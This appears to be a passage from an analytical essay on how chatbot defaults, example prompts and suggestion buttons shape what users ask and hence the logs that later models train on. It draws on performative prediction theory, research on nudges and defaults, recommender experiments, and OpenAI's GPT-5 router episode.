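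These results don't apply neatly to chat logs, because a model wrote every reply. For replies, λ is close to 1 unless the developer adds human input, such as ratings, corrections or written answers. Ratings don't always reflect what people need, as GPT-4o's flattery showed.

### What concentrated prompts change

For a model that learns to answer, the prompt is the input and the reply is the output. Its total loss is a sum over kinds of request, each weighted by how often it appears. The best answer to a lease question minimises the lease part of the sum, and multiplying that part by 0.01 or 0.0001 doesn't change which answer is best. Hardt's proof uses this fact. The released model may change the mix of inputs in any way, and the best answer to each input stays the same as long as every input still appears.

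In the earlier calculation, the button raised dinner plans from 2 to about 7 per cent of requests. If lease questions made up 1 per cent before, they would fall to about 0.95 per cent, but the best reply to a lease question would stay the same. This weakens the argument that retraining turns popularity into a real advantage, because in the ideal case seeing more requests for dinner plans does not make the model better at them, and people with lease questions have no reason to ask for dinner plans instead.

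But Hardt's result doesn't limit how concentrated requests can become. He allows the mix of inputs to shift arbitrarily, so the result would still hold if 90 per cent of requests were for dinner plans.

Software that predicts what users will ask, such as the Codex feature that suggests the next message, is a different case because its output is the user's message, and it learns how often users send each one. Suppose that after a certain kind of reply 60 per cent of users want to say "run the tests" and 40 per cent want to say "explain the change". If the software always suggests the likelier message, and three users in ten accept whatever appears, the share of "run the tests" in the log rises to 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 72 per cent. The next version makes the same suggestion and the share stays at 72 per cent, because seven users in ten still type what they want. If the software instead drew suggestions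 at random in proportion to the log, the share would stay at 60 per cent. Either way, the users who type for themselves keep the loop stable. This assumes that their number does not fall, and one-key suggestions might well reduce it.

### Rare requests, small samples and new habits

The guarantee about best answers fails for requests that disappear from the training data. If no lease questions reach that data, their weight in the sum is zero, and the data don't constrain how the model answers them. A similar gap in the training data led Cursor's model to issue broken commands. Autocomplete can drop a request from its suggestions long before people stop needing it.

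A model also learns less accurately about requests that become rare without disappearing, because real training sets are finite. If a million logged conversations contain 100 about leases and concentration cuts that to 50, the typical error of an average estimated from them rises by about 41 per cent. Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence for finite samples too, but the developer needs enough data at every round, the limit on ε is half as large, and the model ends up only near the stable point. Errors also accumulate because a mistake in one round alters the data for the next, as Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*. They tested this on a language-model router, which affects its own later training by determining which responses the system samples. Standard confidence regions, which count only the current round's sampling error, often missed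 the stable point.

A sample can also mislead if its users react differently from everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) analyse a worst case in which people in the sample react in ways that make the model's predictions come true, while the wider population reacts in ways that make them false. A developer who tests a dinner button on enthusiastic early users could see it succeed but learn little about the people who arrive later.

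Limited capacity is a separate problem. Hardt's proof assumes that the model can choose the best answer to each input independently, but a real model has to use the same settings for many inputs. Suppose one setting controls the length of every reply, and the best length is 300 words for dinner plans and 900 for lease explanations. With squared loss, the best compromise is the average weighted by how common each request is. That is 600 words if the two requests are equally common, and 360 if dinner plans make up nine-tenths of the log, so lease explanations get worse because dinner plans are popular. Large language models have far more capacity than this and can adjust length to the question. The effect is more likely in brief fine-tuning on chat logs, which may change a model's general manner more than its knowledge.

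The original convergence proof also doesn't cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore models the data as depending on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits chatbots better, because users respond to what a model writes, not to its parameters.

The assumption most open to doubt is that users' needs stay fixed. Hardt's basic model treats f* as fixed, and in the original theory, releasing the same model twice produces the same data. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) drops the second assumption and lets people's responses depend on their current state as well as on the model. Chatbot users plausibly behave this way, since someone who first asks for a dinner plan because a button suggested it may come to rely on one every week.

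Suppose, as before, that the button persuades 5 per cent of the remaining users each month, and that one in five of those forms a lasting habit. If nobody drops the habit, the share of users who want dinner plans of their own accord rises from 2 per cent to about 13 per cent in a year, and it does not fall when the developer removes the button. Hardt's analysis covers needs that change and then settle. The scores still converge in that case, but on the needs that users have by then, including any that the button created.

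## The case that good suggestions widen use

A habit created by a suggestion button looks like a distortion only when we compare it with what users would have asked without the button. The third view holds that this is a poor comparison, because an empty box steers people too, towards the few uses they already know. OpenAI treated the empty box as an obstacle when it added example prompts to new ChatGPT conversations in August 2023. TechRadar's *Stopped using ChatGPT?* quotes the company as saying that a "blank page can be intimidating".

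### Habit and the empty box

Functional fixedness is psychologists' term for the tendency to see only a tool's familiar uses. In the classic demonstration, people struggle to see that a box of tacks could also hold a candle. In *Trapped by Expectations*, Liu, Karimnazarov and White (2025) looked for this tendency in 450 people recruited online, more than a quarter of whom had never used ChatGPT. Each spent up to 20 minutes using ChatGPT for one of six tasks, such as ranking three diets. People who often used search engines wrote structured, less conversational prompts and rarely changed them. Frequent users of voice assistants tended to write commands.

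The researchers assigned the tasks, so the study links old habits to certain ways of asking but does not show that they limit what people ask about. Participants also explored without any suggestions. When a reply fell short of their expectations, they wrote more detailed and varied prompts.

### The cafeteria argument

The general argument that no design is neutral comes from *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (2003), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler. They imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever food they reach first. She has to put something first. She could choose the healthiest food, pick at random, or try to give customers what they would choose on their own. But their choices depend on the order, so they may have no independent preference for her to follow. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that some steering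 is unavoidable, and that planners should steer people towards what is good for them while leaving every option open.

A developer who bases new suggestion buttons on the chat history can't tell from it what users would have asked without suggestions, because the old buttons partly shaped that history.

Critics object that steering without disclosure weakens choice, even if every option stays open. A user who clicks the dinner button can't tell whether the developer chose it because it helps people or because it serves the company. This worry is realistic because Kim and colleagues describe suggested prompts as an opportunity to put advertisements into chatbots.

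Sunstein and Thaler reply that a starting point influences people whether or not anyone designed it, so refusing to design one doesn't give users a freer choice. Their later book *Nudge* (2008) adds a publicity test, which says planners should not use any nudge they would be unwilling to defend in public. A developer could meet this test by labelling paid suggestions and explaining how it picks the others.

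The reply works better for follow-up suggestions than for buttons on the opening screen. Defenders of nudges often compare them to satellite navigation, which guides drivers without limiting their freedom, but a driver has already picked the destination. A follow-up suggestion can likewise help a user with a task she has already chosen, whereas a button on the opening screen proposes the task.

The cafeteria argument also doesn't justify showing everyone the same examples. A developer could show each user a random selection from a large pool. The examples would still influence each user, but they would not push everyone in the same direction.

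### Search suggestions in a food-delivery app

The strongest field evidence that good suggestions widen use comes from a randomised experiment with 58,519 users of a leading food-delivery app in Asia, reported in *Recommending What to Search* (Zheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025). For 30 days, one group saw suggested searches in the search bar, while the control group had only the app's usual autocomplete.

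To build its suggestions, the app first collected other searches by people who had made the user's current search. It added searches with a similar meaning, leaving out any that were too close to the original. A model then ranked these candidates using the user's profile, recent behaviour and orders, and the time and place.

Orders rose by 1 to 2 per cent. For every hundred users, the group with suggestions placed about eight more orders with restaurants new to them and four fewer with restaurants they had used in the previous six months.

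Orders also became more evenly spread across the market. Zheng and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every restaurant gets the same number of orders and close to 1 if one restaurant gets nearly all of them. The coefficient was lower in the group with suggestions, both across restaurants and across the app's 700 or so food categories. When the team shuffled users between the groups at random 1,000 times, differences that large appeared less than 5 per cent of the time.

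These effects are small, and not all users saw them. Users who had rarely relied on autocomplete looked at fewer restaurants once they had suggestions, and their orders did not clearly change. The gains appeared only at weekends, when people may have more time to browse. Novelty could explain part of the result, although the gains remained when the team dropped each user's first three sessions. The company later gave the suggestions to all users, according to *Recommending What to Search* (2025), a summary from NTU, the Singapore university where two of the researchers work. After that, the app had no comparison group without suggestions.

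### Plainer searches and more varied orders

The suggestions also changed what people typed for themselves. Users who had them typed about 2.4 per cent more generic searches, such as "fast food", with no clear change in specific ones, such as "McFlurry". Their searches were also shorter on average, by only 0.6 per cent.

A vaguer search can lead to more varied orders because it brings up more restaurants. If ten people each search for their usual dish and order from their usual restaurant, the search log contains ten different entries and the order log shows ten repeat purchases. If all ten instead search for "noodles" and each picks a noodle shop they have never tried, the search log contains one word ten times, while the order log shows ten new choices. A developer who read only the searches would think that use had narrowed.

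In the experiment, the topics of the typed searches did not narrow. They covered about 1 per cent more food categories than the control group's, though the statistical evidence for this increase is weak. Only about a third of the food categories in the suggestions overlapped with the ones that users typed unprompted, so the suggestions could add many new ones.

Suggestions did reduce the share of these searches that users typed in full, from about 36.5 to 34.5 per cent, so the log lost some of the users' own wording. People in the control group typed 7.7 searches each without help and completed 13.3 with autocomplete, while people shown suggestions typed 7.4 and completed 14.1.

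Suggestions can also make searches more specific, though even useful ones can leave a service's other models out of date. *Policy-Grounded Dynamic Facet Suggestions for Job Search* (2026) describes a job-search service that offered ways to refine a search. People began to combine more requirements, such as a job title, an industry and a type of workplace. These searches differed from those the service's other models usually handled, and the models' results sometimes became less relevant until the models adapted.

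### From meals to chatbots

We can infer little about chat logs from the effect on orders in a food app. The app answers a vague search with a list of restaurants, and the variety comes from what people pick. A chatbot usually answers with one reply from one model. If ten people type "dinner ideas", they may get ten similar replies, so the log would contain little variety unless their follow-up messages differed.

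Suggestions might also help chatbot users more than restaurant customers, because people know what a restaurant does but many don't know what a chatbot can do. We can't tell from the food experiment how much more.

Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Passive and Active*, studied a working chatbot run by ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. Its software chose opening prompts based on which earlier suggestions people had clicked. The most popular 1 per cent of prompts received 70 per cent of all displays. Wu and colleagues point out that a chatbot has a remedy that an ordinary shop lacks, because its users can ignore the suggestions and type whatever they like. The developer can learn from these messages what the suggestions are missing.

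Adding those messages to the training data made the system worse at predicting clicks, because the messages people type are far less tidy than the suggested prompts. The team therefore trained the system to ignore differences in style and group messages by meaning, so that it could correct for each group's popularity. In a live test, the number of different prompts the chatbot displayed rose by 31 per cent, and the number people clicked rose by 57 per cent. The share of users who used the feature rose by only about half a per cent.

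This is good evidence that a developer can loosen a feedback loop by learning from what users type. It is weaker evidence that suggestions widen use, because the test compared new suggestions with old ones, not with an empty box. A count of different prompts also doesn't show whether the top 1 per cent still dominated.

### What PromptHelper changed

The PromptHelper study compared a chatbot with and without suggestions. Each participant did four ten-minute writing tasks, two creative and two academic, with suggestions switched on for one task of each kind. Task order varied between participants. The suggestions covered several types of help, such as brainstorming, editing and feedback, and included bracketed alternatives to encourage people to adapt them.

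After each task, participants rated the experience on seven-point scales. Ratings for exploration rose in both kinds of writing. Ratings for how expressive they could be rose overall, but the increase was clear only in academic writing. Kim and colleagues found no significant change in mental effort, frustration, usability or whether the results were worth the effort. With 32 participants, the study could easily have missed small changes.

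All these outcomes are participants' impressions. One of the exploration questions asked whether it was easy to explore many different ideas, not whether they made more varied requests. Some participants said some suggestions took them in directions they would not have found alone, but one copied the suggestions word for word so as not to "confuse the AI". Kim and colleagues did not report whether the prompts became more varied.

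Measurements of people's actual ideas are less encouraging. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compared participants' ideas before and after they worked with a model. In an exploratory analysis, the ideas became less diverse both when the model offered suggestions and when it led the work.

### One person's variety and everyone's

Individual variety is the range of things that one person asks for, and collective variety is the range across all users. Suggestions can increase individual variety while reducing collective variety. Suppose 100 people each use a chatbot for two tasks, and their 200 requests are spread evenly over 50 tasks. A new button then suggests asking for a dinner plan, which nobody had done before, and everyone does. Each person now uses the chatbot for three tasks instead of two, but a third of all requests are for dinner plans, and the chance that two requests picked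 at random are for the same task rises from 2 to 12 per cent.

If the developer instead spread its suggestions evenly over the original 50 tasks and gave each person one that was new to her, everyone would still gain a third task and the chance would stay at 2 per cent. Developers pool their users' logs, so variety across all users matters more for training data than variety in each person's use.

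*Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, by Hosanagar and Daniel Fleder, used a model to show that recommendations could push each person towards products that were new to them but often the same as those recommended to others. Lee and Hosanagar (2019), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, then measured variety for each person and across all customers on the Canadian website of a large retailer. The experiment covered about 1.1 million visitors over two weeks in 2013. A tenth of them saw products that other viewers of the same item had also viewed, another tenth saw products that its buyers had also bought, and the rest saw no recommendations.

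Purchases across all shoppers became more concentrated with either kind of recommendation. The best-selling product subcategory had a 5.6 per cent share among people who saw what others had bought, compared with 2.2 per cent among people who saw no recommendations. The variety each shopper bought hardly changed overall, though it rose for films. Less popular products sold more, but popular ones gained more, so the less popular products lost market share. Lee and Hosanagar explain that people explored, but similar people explored the same products. The results for individual shoppers are less certain because most buyers bought only one item.

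Personal recommendations can have the opposite effect. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, 2020) reports an experiment on Spotify in which some users saw podcasts matched to their musical taste and others saw podcasts popular with people of their age and sex or similar groups.

| Experiment | Suggestions tested | Compared with | Individual variety | Collective variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
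| Lee and Hosanagar | Products other shoppers viewed or bought | No recommendations | Little change; up for films | Down |
| Holtz | Podcasts matched to the listener | Podcasts popular in the listener's group | Down 11.5% | Up 6% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Searches related to the user's own | Autocomplete only | Up | Up |

A fixed set of example prompts is more like the popular podcasts than the personal ones, since many people see the same few items. Replacing it with personal suggestions might therefore make each user's requests less varied and the pooled log more varied. The food app may have increased both kinds of variety because it filtered out near-duplicates and mostly suggested broad searches, leaving users to choose the restaurant. None of the three experiments tested that explanation.

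Experiments on writing suggest that the source of the ideas matters too. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that people who received story ideas from an AI wrote stories more like one another's. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the experiment with ideas from a varied set of AI personas and found no significant increase in similarity. The repeat had only 97 stories, compared with 293 in the original, but its estimates showed slightly more variety, so an increase in similarity as large as the original is unlikely.

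*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) extends the comparison with a model that predicts how varied people's stories would be as more of them used AI. When everyone used the same AI agent and it strongly shaped their stories, collective variety fell as use spread, but a mix of agents largely preserved it. PromptHelper drew all its suggestions from one model, GPT-5.1, so the obvious missing test is to compare its participants' prompts with one another.

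## How often people keep a default

A chatbot's default model answers everyone who doesn't pick another, so it can affect millions of conversations. How much it changes the usage log depends on how many of those people would otherwise have picked a different model. Studies of organ donation, pensions and web search all find that many people keep a default they would not have chosen. They do so for different reasons, and the effect of changing a setting depends on which reason applies.

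### Why defaults hold

Changing a default takes effort. Someone who wants a different model has to find the menu, compare unfamiliar names, and choose one. Governments can make opting out harder. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) mention that Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, but later required a notarised statement.

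People may also take a default as advice. A user may suppose that OpenAI picked the model that suits most people, just as a new employee may suppose that the company picked a sensible pension fund. This effect is weaker when people distrust whoever set the default. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, also encourages people to keep the default. They treat it as something they already have, so they give more weight to what they would lose by switching than to what they would gain.

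Many people keep a default because they never think about changing it. Making the change easier has no effect on them, so inattention is a separate cause from effort.

Organ donation is the standard example. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) recounts an online experiment that asked people whether they would be donors. 82 per cent agreed when the default was to donate, 79 per cent when there was no default, and 42 per cent when the default was not to donate. Participants could change the preset answer with one click, so effort explains little of the 40-point gap. Compared with having no default, the default to donate raised agreement by only three points, while the default not to donate lowered it by 37. In this experiment, the default mattered mostly when it went against what most people chose without one.

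Countries differ even more. Jachimowicz and colleagues put consent in the high nineties where citizens are donors unless they object, and in the tens where citizens have to sign up. Actual donation rates differ much less. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020), in *Does changing defaults save lives?*, conclude that donation and transplant rates are higher under presumed consent, but that it is only one factor among many. The researchers who ran the online experiment estimated the increase at about 16 per cent, from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people. A developer who looked only at users' settings could similarly overestimate a default's effect, because nearly every user would appear to have chosen the default model even though their requests might be much the same as before.

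*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) compared American employees hired before and after automatic enrolment in retirement savings plans. White reports that 86 per cent of new employees took part when enrolment was the default, against 50 per cent when they had to sign up. Many of those enrolled automatically also kept the default contribution rate and fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice.

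### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 results on defaults from 73,675 participants. To compare studies with different outcomes, they used Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The average d was 0.68. In studies of yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised its share by 27 percentage points on average. But 10 of the 58 results showed no clear effect, and in two the default clearly made people less likely to choose the option.

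The 27 points are the difference between opposite defaults, because the team included only studies that compared opting in with opting out. Adding a default where people previously had to choose may do much less, as in the donation experiment, where the difference was three points.

Defaults had larger effects in consumer decisions than elsewhere. They also had larger effects when two trained raters judged that people would see the default as advice or as the status quo. The raters' scores for ease did not explain differences in effect size, but few of the experiments varied how hard it was to switch, so this is weak evidence against effort as a cause. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) separately estimates the effect of defaults at 0.58. That estimate is based on only 14 observations and has a plausible range of 0.17 to 1.00.

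Much of the recent dispute is about nudges in general. A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any of them or changing the incentives much. Defaults are one kind, and others include reminders, simpler letters and rearranged menus. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect size of d = 0.43. The largest effects came from nudges that alter the structure of a choice, a group that includes defaults.

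Studies that find no effect often go unpublished, because researchers don't submit them or journals reject them, so published averages tend to be too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, re-analysed the same data with statistical models that adjust for the missing studies. The average effect fell from a d of 0.43 to 0.04. If half of a group would choose an option unprompted, a d of 0.43 means about 71 per cent choose it after the nudge, and a d of 0.04 means about 52 per cent.

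For structure nudges, the corrected average was 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and Maier and colleagues call the evidence undecided. They did not estimate defaults separately, so the conclusion in their title applies to the average nudge and leaves the size of the default effect open.

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also estimated an average effect of about zero in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, using a different correction. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt both results. Of the published estimates, 91 per cent are positive. The corrections assume that the true effects form a symmetrical bell curve, so if its centre is near zero, nearly half of all nudges must backfire, and most of the studies showing this must be missing from the published record. But the data can't distinguish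 this from a case in which most nudges do very little, a few do a lot and hardly any backfire. Even in the corrected models, nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model.

In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) avoided the problem of missing studies by collecting every trial that two American government "nudge units" had run. The 126 trials in their main analysis covered 23 million people, and the average nudge raised the share who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, from a base of 17.2 per cent. In 26 trials from academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points. The typical journal nudge reached 484 people, too few to detect an effect of one or two points, while the typical government nudge reached about 10,000. In the version published in 2022, they attribute about 70 per cent of the gap in average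 effects to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

Neither figure includes defaults. DellaVigna and Linos dropped the one government trial that changed a default. They note that nudge units can rarely change defaults, which tend to have larger effects.

| Evidence | What it covers | Average before correction | After correction for missing studies |
|---|---|---|---|
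| Jachimowicz and colleagues | Defaults, opting out against opting in | d = 0.68 | d = 0.80 |
| Mertens and colleagues, corrected by Maier and colleagues | Nudges of all kinds | d = 0.43 | d = 0.04 |
| The same data, structure nudges only | Defaults and other changes to the arrangement of options | d = 0.58 | d = 0.12 |
| DellaVigna and Linos, academic trials | Nudges without defaults | 8.7 points | 3.2 points |
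| DellaVigna and Linos, government trials | Nudges without defaults | 1.4 points | Not needed |

The correction in the first row is upward because Jachimowicz and colleagues' method suggested that some large effects were missing. They advise caution, since checks of this kind are unreliable when results vary so much. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) argue in *Meaningless Means #2*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, that the 8.7-point figure, like many such averages, combines results that aren't meaningfully comparable.

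The most useful distinction for AI products is between choices that last and choices people must make again. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) makes this distinction when discussing nudges. Someone who joins a pension plan stays in it without further action, whereas someone on a diet has to resist cake every day. A default model is like the pension plan, and so is the setting that controls whether developers may train on a user's chats. An example prompt is more like the diet, because users decide whether to click it in every session and nothing happens if they ignore it. The 1.4-point effect of government letters and emails may be a better first guess for an example prompt than the 27-point effect of defaults, though a letter about a savings plan is very different from a button that suggests a dinner question.

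### What a search-engine experiment separates

Averages across many studies don't show why people keep a default. To find out, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment, reported in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, with 2,354 Americans who used desktop or laptop computers. Of these participants, 96 per cent did most of their searches on Google. A browser extension recorded their searches for two months after the experiment began.

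The team considered three reasons why Google users don't move to Bing, besides a real preference for Google. Switching might cost effort, people might not be paying attention, or they might think Bing is worse than it is because they have never tried it. In simplified form, their model is:

share using the other search engine = (1 − φ) × S(q − c)

Here φ is the share of people who never pay attention to the choice, q is how much better attentive people think the other engine is (negative if they think it is worse), and c is the cost of switching, spread over the time they would use the other engine. The function S converts the difference between q and c into the share of people whose own tastes would lead them to switch. Each treatment changed a different part of this formula.

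One group had to say which search engine they wanted, and the survey then guided them through the settings. A forced choice removes inattention and most of the effort of switching, but it does not change beliefs about quality. It raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points, so hardly any Google users were staying only because of inattention or effort. By contrast, 16 per cent of Bing users moved to Google when they had to choose.

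Another group was offered money to use Bing for two weeks, after which they could choose freely. Of the Google users offered $10, 58 per cent switched, and 33 per cent of those stayed with Bing afterwards. Of those who stayed, 64 per cent said Bing was better than they had expected. For some users, then, the default worked by keeping them from learning about the alternative. Many also cared little which search engine they used, since an offer of $1 raised Bing's share to 32 per cent.

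A third group was offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and nobody reminded them to change back. Of the 81 per cent who accepted, two-thirds were still using Bing after a week and 46 per cent after two months. When the team asked some of those who stayed why, 35 per cent said they wanted to keep using Bing, and 44 per cent said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much trouble.

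Allcott and colleagues fit the model to all these results and estimate that the cost of switching is negligible but that 34 per cent of users are persistently inattentive. The survey answers suggest a lower number, about 20 per cent of the people who accepted the offer, because 46 per cent stayed and 44 per cent of those did so through neglect. Both numbers are uncertain, since people may not report their own forgetfulness accurately and the survey let them tick more than one answer.

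The people in the third group also had to agree to the change, because a browser extension can't alter the default by itself. People who will use Bing for $10 probably dislike it less than those who won't, so the 46 per cent may be too high for a default that a company changes without asking.

The team also used the model to compare policies. Making Bing the default on every browser would raise its share by 40 points but cost the average user about $71 a year, because many people would stay with an engine they like much less. Asking people to choose when they first install a browser would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 points. Making Bing the default and asking people to choose some time later would cut Google's share by about 17 points and leave users about as well off as before. A chatbot developer who wanted to know which model people prefer could likewise let them try a model before asking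 them to choose.

Allcott and colleagues also tested whether popularity improves the product, a claim on which the concentration view depends. Using Microsoft's search logs, they estimated how much Bing's results for a new query improved as more people entered it. The gains shrank quickly. With all of Google's data, the share of Bing searches that led to a click would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent, and in simulations this feedback hardly changed how many people used each engine. They call this part speculative, and a search engine learns from clicks differently from how a chatbot learns from conversations. Still, the findings are evidence against the idea that extra use of a default soon makes it much better than its rivals.

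### ChatGPT's automatic router

In August 2025, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT selects a model by default. Until then, users who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, had to select one from a menu. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a router, software that reads each message and sends it to either a fast model or a reasoning model, so users could get the slower, more capable model without selecting it.

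Willison (2025) quotes figures that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave within days of the change. Under the old menu, free users could select a reasoning model, but fewer than 1 per cent used one on a given day. After the change, 7 per cent did. Among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, the share rose from 7 to 24 per cent.

The whole rise can't be attributed to the router. OpenAI also changed its limits on reasoning messages at the same time, so some people may have used reasoning more because they were allowed to. GPT-5 was new and heavily publicised, which would have led people to experiment. The daily figures also combine people the router sent to a reasoning model with people who selected one themselves.

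The figures also don't show why people had kept to the fast model before. The router removed the effort of choosing a model, made it unnecessary to notice the choice, and gave people experience of reasoning models, all at once. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, those three changes had very different effects. If OpenAI had made a random group of users pick a model before their next chat, it could have learned how many wanted reasoning but had never got round to selecting it.

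Four months later OpenAI withdrew the router from free users and subscribers to its $5 Go plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which draws on reporting by WIRED. These users now got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless they selected a reasoning model. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. A person familiar with the matter said that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Reasoning models cost more to run, so OpenAI also had a financial motive.

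If the waiting did drive people away, studies of defaults miss part of what happened, because they usually count who keeps the default and who changes it, but a chatbot user can also close the app. Users who leave disappear from the log, which makes the default look more acceptable than it was. The episode supports the view that users' needs limit what a default can do, although in this case OpenAI reversed the change itself and few users had to change a setting.

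The router's effect on what people asked is less clear, because Altman's figures count only which model answered. A free user whose question about a lease went to the reasoning model would probably have typed the same question a month earlier, though people might have begun to ask harder questions once they had seen better answers. The router certainly changed some of the replies in the log, which matters if OpenAI trains later models on them.

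OpenAI said it might bring the router back for free users once the technology improved. In October 2026, Free and Go users still had a different default model from subscribers on the more expensive plans. The most informative number to have would be the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day after the reversal. If it fell back below 1 per cent, four months with the router had taught few people to want one. If it stayed well above that, some had learned to select one themselves, as a third of the Google users chose Bing after two weeks with it.

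## How far example prompts change what people ask

Unlike a default, which applies to people who do nothing, an example prompt affects only people who read it. A reader who clicks the dinner button may have been about to type the same request, so the button supplies only the wording. She may ask for a dinner plan she would never have thought of. Or the button may distract her from the question she had in mind. Randomised experiments in online shops and a web browser bear on all three possibilities, but there is much less evidence from chatbots.

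### Words already in the search bar

Sun (2025), in *How Does Prepopulating Search Bars with Keywords Affect Online Consumer Behavior?*, reports a field experiment with 72,587 customers of a large shopping platform. The app randomly gave each customer either an empty search bar or one already containing a word for a popular product category, a category the customer had recently browsed, or a niche category. *Prepopulated Search Bars Can Significantly Boost Online Sales, According to Research* (INFORMS, 2025), a press release from the study's publisher, describes the niche words as unrelated to the customer's past searches.

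Compared with an empty search bar, trending words raised the share of customers who bought something by 10.4 per cent and spending by 8.8 per cent. Personal words raised them by 21 and 17 per cent respectively, and niche words had almost no effect. These increases are relative, so if 5 customers in 100 would have bought something with an empty bar, about 5.5 would with a trending word and about 6 with a personal one.

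Suggestions seem to work best where demand already exists. The personal word refers to something the customer was just looking at, and the trending word refers to something many people want. Putting a niche interest in the search bar did not make it popular, which supports the view that users' needs limit what a developer can do. This pattern also means that a developer who tests example prompts and keeps the ones that work will tend to keep the popular ones.

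The niche result may arise partly because niche categories make up so few purchases. If a category accounts for one purchase in a thousand, a word that doubled its sales would raise total purchases by only 0.1 per cent, which could easily go undetected in an experiment of this size. Niche words may therefore have a large effect on a few people without visibly changing the total.

Sun also counted the searches that customers typed themselves. Trending words did not reduce these searches, so the suggested searches added to the usual ones. Personal words did reduce them, which suggests that some customers accepted the prefilled word instead of typing their own. Customers used the app's other navigation tools as much as before with either kind of word.

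Whether an example prompt adds requests or replaces them matters for a usage log. Consider a log of 100,000 requests, 1,000 of them about leases. If a button adds 5,000 requests for dinner plans, all 1,000 lease questions remain. If those requests instead replace 5,000 others at random, about 50 lease questions disappear. The share of lease questions falls to about 0.95 per cent either way, but in the second case the next model has fewer of them to learn from. The Codex feature that predicts a user's next message resembles the personal word, so it probably replaces more typing than a general example on an opening screen does.

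### Suggestions that change later searches

Suggestions can also change the words people choose for themselves. *Priming in Search* reports a large randomised experiment on food delivery with Meituan, a Chinese services platform. Some customers saw a list of popular kinds of search drawn from other customers' queries. They made more broad searches and fewer specific ones, and their queries were shorter and closer to the kinds on the list. They spent less time composing queries but put more effort into browsing the results, and they bought more.

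If Meituan drew its next list from these queries, the kinds of search already on the list would have an advantage. In the food-app experiment by Zheng and colleagues, which based suggestions on each user's own searches, the range of topics people typed did not narrow. A list that shows everyone what is popular seems more likely to make people's requests more similar.

Suggestions can also make requests more specific. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Platform Information Provision and Consumer Search*, studied a tool on one of China's largest shopping platforms. When a customer searched for a general term such as "headphones", the tool suggested narrower searches with pictures, such as "bluetooth headphones". Everyone who entered the same general term saw the same suggestions. On their first day, customers with the tool made 495 per cent more of these narrower searches than customers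 without it. The increase is large partly because people rarely search this narrowly on their own.

On the first day, the tool had no effect on orders or spending. Over the next 24 weeks, customers with the tool placed 1.6 per cent more orders and spent 3.2 per cent more, and products outside the top sellers gained most. By the end of the experiment, only 15 per cent of spending came directly from searches the tool had supported. Customers had also begun to use longer search terms and to type the suggested words in their own searches.

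Counting clicks can therefore understate a suggestion's influence. If chatbot users learn in the same way, a developer who removes every clicked prompt from the training data will still keep the requests that people learned from the buttons and typed themselves. A short test would also miss most of this effect. Fang and colleagues warn that platforms usually run short experiments, which in this case would have shown that the tool had no effect on sales.

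### Suggestions that crowd out memory

Psychologists have long known that people who have learned a list of words remember fewer of them if they see some of the list while trying to recall it, an effect called part-set cueing. Bharadhwaj and Srivastava (2018), in *New tab page recommendations cause a strong suppression of exploratory web browsing*, suspected that the website icons on a browser's new-tab page have the same effect.

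Eighty volunteers installed a Firefox extension that replaced their new-tab page and recorded the sites they visited over two months. Every five days, the extension switched between four displays: the person's most visited sites, their least visited sites, Firefox's usual mixture of frequent and recent sites, and a blank page. The researchers did not tell the volunteers that the display would change. Afterwards, 70 of the 80 rated their awareness of anything odd at 4 or less on a ten-point scale.

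The average volunteer visited 15 per cent more different sites with the blank page than with Firefox's usual display. Icons for the least-visited sites had about the same effect as no icons, so the narrowing seems to come from showing people the sites they already visit often, not from the icons themselves. All 80 volunteers visited more sites with the blank page. Results this uniform are unusual in data on everyday behaviour, which is a good reason to replicate the study.

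Bharadhwaj and Srivastava then looked at visits that depended on memory alone, in which someone typed the address of a rarely visited site that was not on display. These visits rose by about half with the blank page. Almost all of the increase came when people started from the new-tab page, where the icons normally appear, rather than from a tab that was already open. This makes it much more likely that removing the icons caused the increase.

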